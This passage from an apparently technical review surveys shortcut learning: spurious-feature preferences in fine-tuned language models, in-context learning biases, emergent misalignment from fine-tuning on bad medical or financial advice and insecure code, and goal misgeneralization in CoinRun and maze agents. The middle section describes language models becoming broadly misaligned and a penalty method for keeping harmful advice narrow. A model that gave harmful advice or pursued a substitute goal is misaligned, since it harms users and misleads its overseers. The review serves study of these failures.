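|---|---|---|
| The number 1 appears | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 176 | 0.002 |
| Any two neighboring numbers are equal | 242 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 398 | 0.001 |

With the easiest core feature, the network made no errors once 0.1% of its 200,000 training examples were counterexamples. With the hardest, it kept relying on the spurious feature even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data. (Sending 200,000 binary labels directly takes only 200 kilobits. The two longest descriptions exceed this because classifiers trained on too little data made confident mistakes.)

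Lovering and colleagues then generated 20 sets of English sentences and fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one set, the core feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is a counterexample because "lawyer" is singular but the sentence is ungrammatical. For each set, they found the smallest share of counterexamples a model needed to classify the test sentences almost perfectly.

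The easier the core feature was relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained language model. When the core feature was the easier one, models used it even if the training data contained no counterexamples. The preference for easy features therefore appears in pretrained language models too.

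Part of this correlation is built into the method. On the English sentences, the core feature's description length comes from a classifier that separates counterexamples from sentences with both features, and the fine-tuned model has to learn the same distinction. But for BERT, that length alone had a correlation of only 0.44 with the share of counterexamples needed, while the spurious feature's length had a correlation of −0.71. A shortage of examples for learning the core feature would not alone explain why the ease of the spurious feature matters so much.

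Lovering and colleagues caution that they have not shown that extractability is the cause, which would require changing it before fine-tuning. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) comes closer by comparing versions of the language model RoBERTa with different amounts of pretraining. When surface and linguistic features both fit the fine-tuning labels, the models preferred the linguistic one only after abundant pretraining. All the models in that comparison could learn the features separately, so being able to extract a feature was not enough to make a model prefer it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the result to training with rewards.

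### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 labeled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. For instance, the positive examples might all be favorable film reviews and the negative ones unfavorable restaurant reviews. They then tested the models on 1,200 examples in which the two features disagreed, such as favorable restaurant reviews.

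Both the original GPT-3 and the version trained to follow instructions generally labeled reviews by sentiment rather than by topic, length, final punctuation or the presence of a particular word. On tasks with pairs of texts, the original tended to rely on shallow cues such as word overlap, while the instruction-trained version tended to rely on meaning. On online comments, neither showed a clear preference between toxicity and features such as the group mentioned.

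The preference for sentiment fits extractability better than it fits a bias toward rules that are simple on the surface. Such a bias would favor punctuation, because checking whether a review ends in an exclamation mark requires only one character. But sentiment may be as easy to use as punctuation for a model trained on many reviews. Si and colleagues did not measure extractability, so this explanation is a conjecture.

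Prompts could shift the preference but not always reverse it. When the intended feature was the shallow one, the instruction-trained model followed it in 30.5% of cases on average. Instructions that named the feature raised this to 54.7%, and explanations attached to each example raised it to 64.3%. But the model still followed sentiment over punctuation, even when instructions or unambiguous examples favored punctuation. Si and colleagues ran these tests in January 2023, and the results may not hold for current models, since the difference between the two versions of GPT-3 suggests that later training can change such preferences.

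### Narrow and general solutions in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful answers in one narrow domain, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) asked why training does not produce a model that gives bad advice only about medicine. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

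Mixing in good advice from other domains did not separate the two behaviors. The general misalignment disappeared only when bad medical advice was so diluted that the model gave it less than 5% of the time. To get a narrow solution, they added a penalty for changing the model's behavior elsewhere:

$$\text{loss on bad medical advice} \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{fine-tuned model},\ \text{original model}\big),$$

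where the second term measures how far the two models' predictions differ on non-medical examples. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

Turner and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions for three kinds of fine-tuning: a single vector added to one layer's activations, and two sizes of low-rank adapter, which is a small trainable addition to frozen weights. They made three comparisons:

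- They rescaled each solution to different weight norms. The narrow solution usually needed a larger norm to reach its lowest training loss, and even then its loss was higher than the general solution's.
- They replaced the learned weights $x$ with $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$, where $y$ is noise perpendicular to $x$. The narrow solution's performance deteriorated faster.
- They removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution. The model returned to the general one.

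Turner and colleagues measured simplicity by weight norm, which gradient descent minimizes in the maximum-margin theory, so some of the shortcut research uses "simple" in the same sense. They did not measure frequency, description length, or the number of linear pieces, which Shah and colleagues counted. The norm also measures a change to a pretrained model. A small change can make the model broadly misaligned only if pretraining has already given it some general representation of misalignment, so this sense of "simple" is closer to extractability than to any property of the training text.

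Every training question here is medical, so the topic cannot help predict the label, whereas in Waterbirds two different features can each predict it. The training data therefore fit both "always give bad advice" and "give bad advice if the question is medical" equally well, but the first is plausibly shorter to describe.

The lower training loss also complicates the comparison, because a preference for the solution that fits better needs no bias toward simplicity. In the discussion of the post, a co-author suggested that a narrow model sometimes fails to recognize a medical question and then incurs a high loss. For example, a model that gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 on 95% of questions and 0.01 on the rest has an average loss of 0.33, while a model that always gives it 0.75 has a loss of 0.29. A commenter objected that language models recognize medical questions easily,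 and the co-author presented the idea only as a possibility.

The penalty also favors the general solution in these tests. The general solution was trained to minimize only the loss on medical advice, while the narrow one was trained to minimize that loss plus the penalty. It is therefore unsurprising that the narrow solution fits the medical data less well and moves once the penalty is removed. The direction of the move is more informative, because training could have ended at a nearby narrow solution and did not.

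In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such alternatives by varying the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a meaningfully better-aligned model at a similar or lower training loss. This agrees with Turner and colleagues, but changing the learning-rate schedule is a mild intervention, so the runs may all have reached the same kind of solution.

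*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) questions how broadly the general solution applies. It measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the center of the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. Prompts farther away drew less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model that had learned to be harmful regardless of the prompt would not show this pattern. The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts harm on single prompts, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best-performing layer. For three of the four datasets, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which could itself make harmful answers more likely.

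Li and colleagues also rewrote the training examples without changing their content. Code-format versions produced much less misalignment than advice-format versions, with an average drop of 52.5%. In one model, the activation directions associated with misalignment were similar after training on medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77) but unrelated after training on medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Turner and colleagues used only medical advice in their comparison, so the efficient direction they found may represent advice-giving rather than misalignment itself.

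Surface features can also distort these experiments. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated harmful and safe financial advice in fine-tuning. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and further harmful training did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, further harmful training could misalign the realigned model again. They used one base model and did not test whether it had relied on length as a shortcut.

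### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

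The coin still had some effect on the agents' behavior. Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to estimate how often an agent that ignored it would miss it. Agents missed a visible coin somewhat less often, even if they had been trained only with the coin at the end of the level.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior, and more randomization helped further. The exceptions that make up 5% of Waterbirds help much less, probably because a network can memorize those few images, while the game generates many different levels. The coin positions used in training also don't need to cover the whole level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also collected coins placed elsewhere.

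Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in mazes where it was always in the upper right corner, and the agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Enlarging the region where the cheese could appear during training helped, but the agents continued to use location until the region was quite large.

Two parts of the same agent can also learn different cues. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the final wall, and the coin's presence had no discernible effect on them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

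These experiments show which goal the agents prefer, but they do not isolate availability as the cause. In the original levels, "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward, so predictivity cannot explain the preference, but the two goals differ in several other ways. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn a substitute goal because it uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback, but they did not vary either one separately. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) verified in similar environments that low reward came mainly from competent pursuit of a substitute goal, but this does not explain why the agents chose that goal.

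### Color, shape and what an agent can see

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring color to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that reducing the images to the agent's resolution had made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems about 20% of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference and trained over 1,000 agents in a smaller maze. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem.

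Their explanation is that an agent receives separate red, green and blue images, and yellow appears in both the red and green images. An agent that learned to find the yellow line in the green image cannot see a red line on a black background. An apparent preference for color over shape can therefore depend on which objects are visible in the image the agent uses. In support of this, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variance in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Agents trained identically except for the random seed made different choices.

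Ramanauskas and Şimşek came close to varying availability alone when they replaced the textured backgrounds with black in training and testing. The results for red and green lines became much more alike. The reward and the goal object had not changed, so the textured backgrounds had probably made one color channel easier to use than the other. However, they did not measure how easily agents could detect the line in each channel.

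In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more combinations, training agents to reach objects that each had one of three colors and one of four shapes. Their agents generalized more by shape than by color, the reverse of the 2021 result. When some agents then trained on a second object that shared a feature with the first, they valued the shared feature more and the new feature less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation.

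Their model of these preferences shows why the comparison fits. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises that sum to a fixed target. In the simplest version, each feature receives a share of the increase proportional to the square of its salience. Suppose shape is twice as salient as color. After training on a red cross, the cross shape holds 80% of the target value and red holds 20%. If the next goal is a black cross, the shape already supplies 80%, so black receives a fifth of the missing 20%, or 4%. Without the earlier training, black would have received 20%.

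The full model, which also lets training on one feature affect the value of another, predicted the choices of 298 agents better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. A version without the order of training did almost as well, so the order effects are real but account for little of the variation. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, which is a concern given how much the seed mattered in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's work. They also inferred salience from the agents' choices, so it cannot independently explain those choices. A more direct test would make one feature of the goal larger or fainter while keeping the rewards the same, as Hermann and colleagues did with circles and squares.
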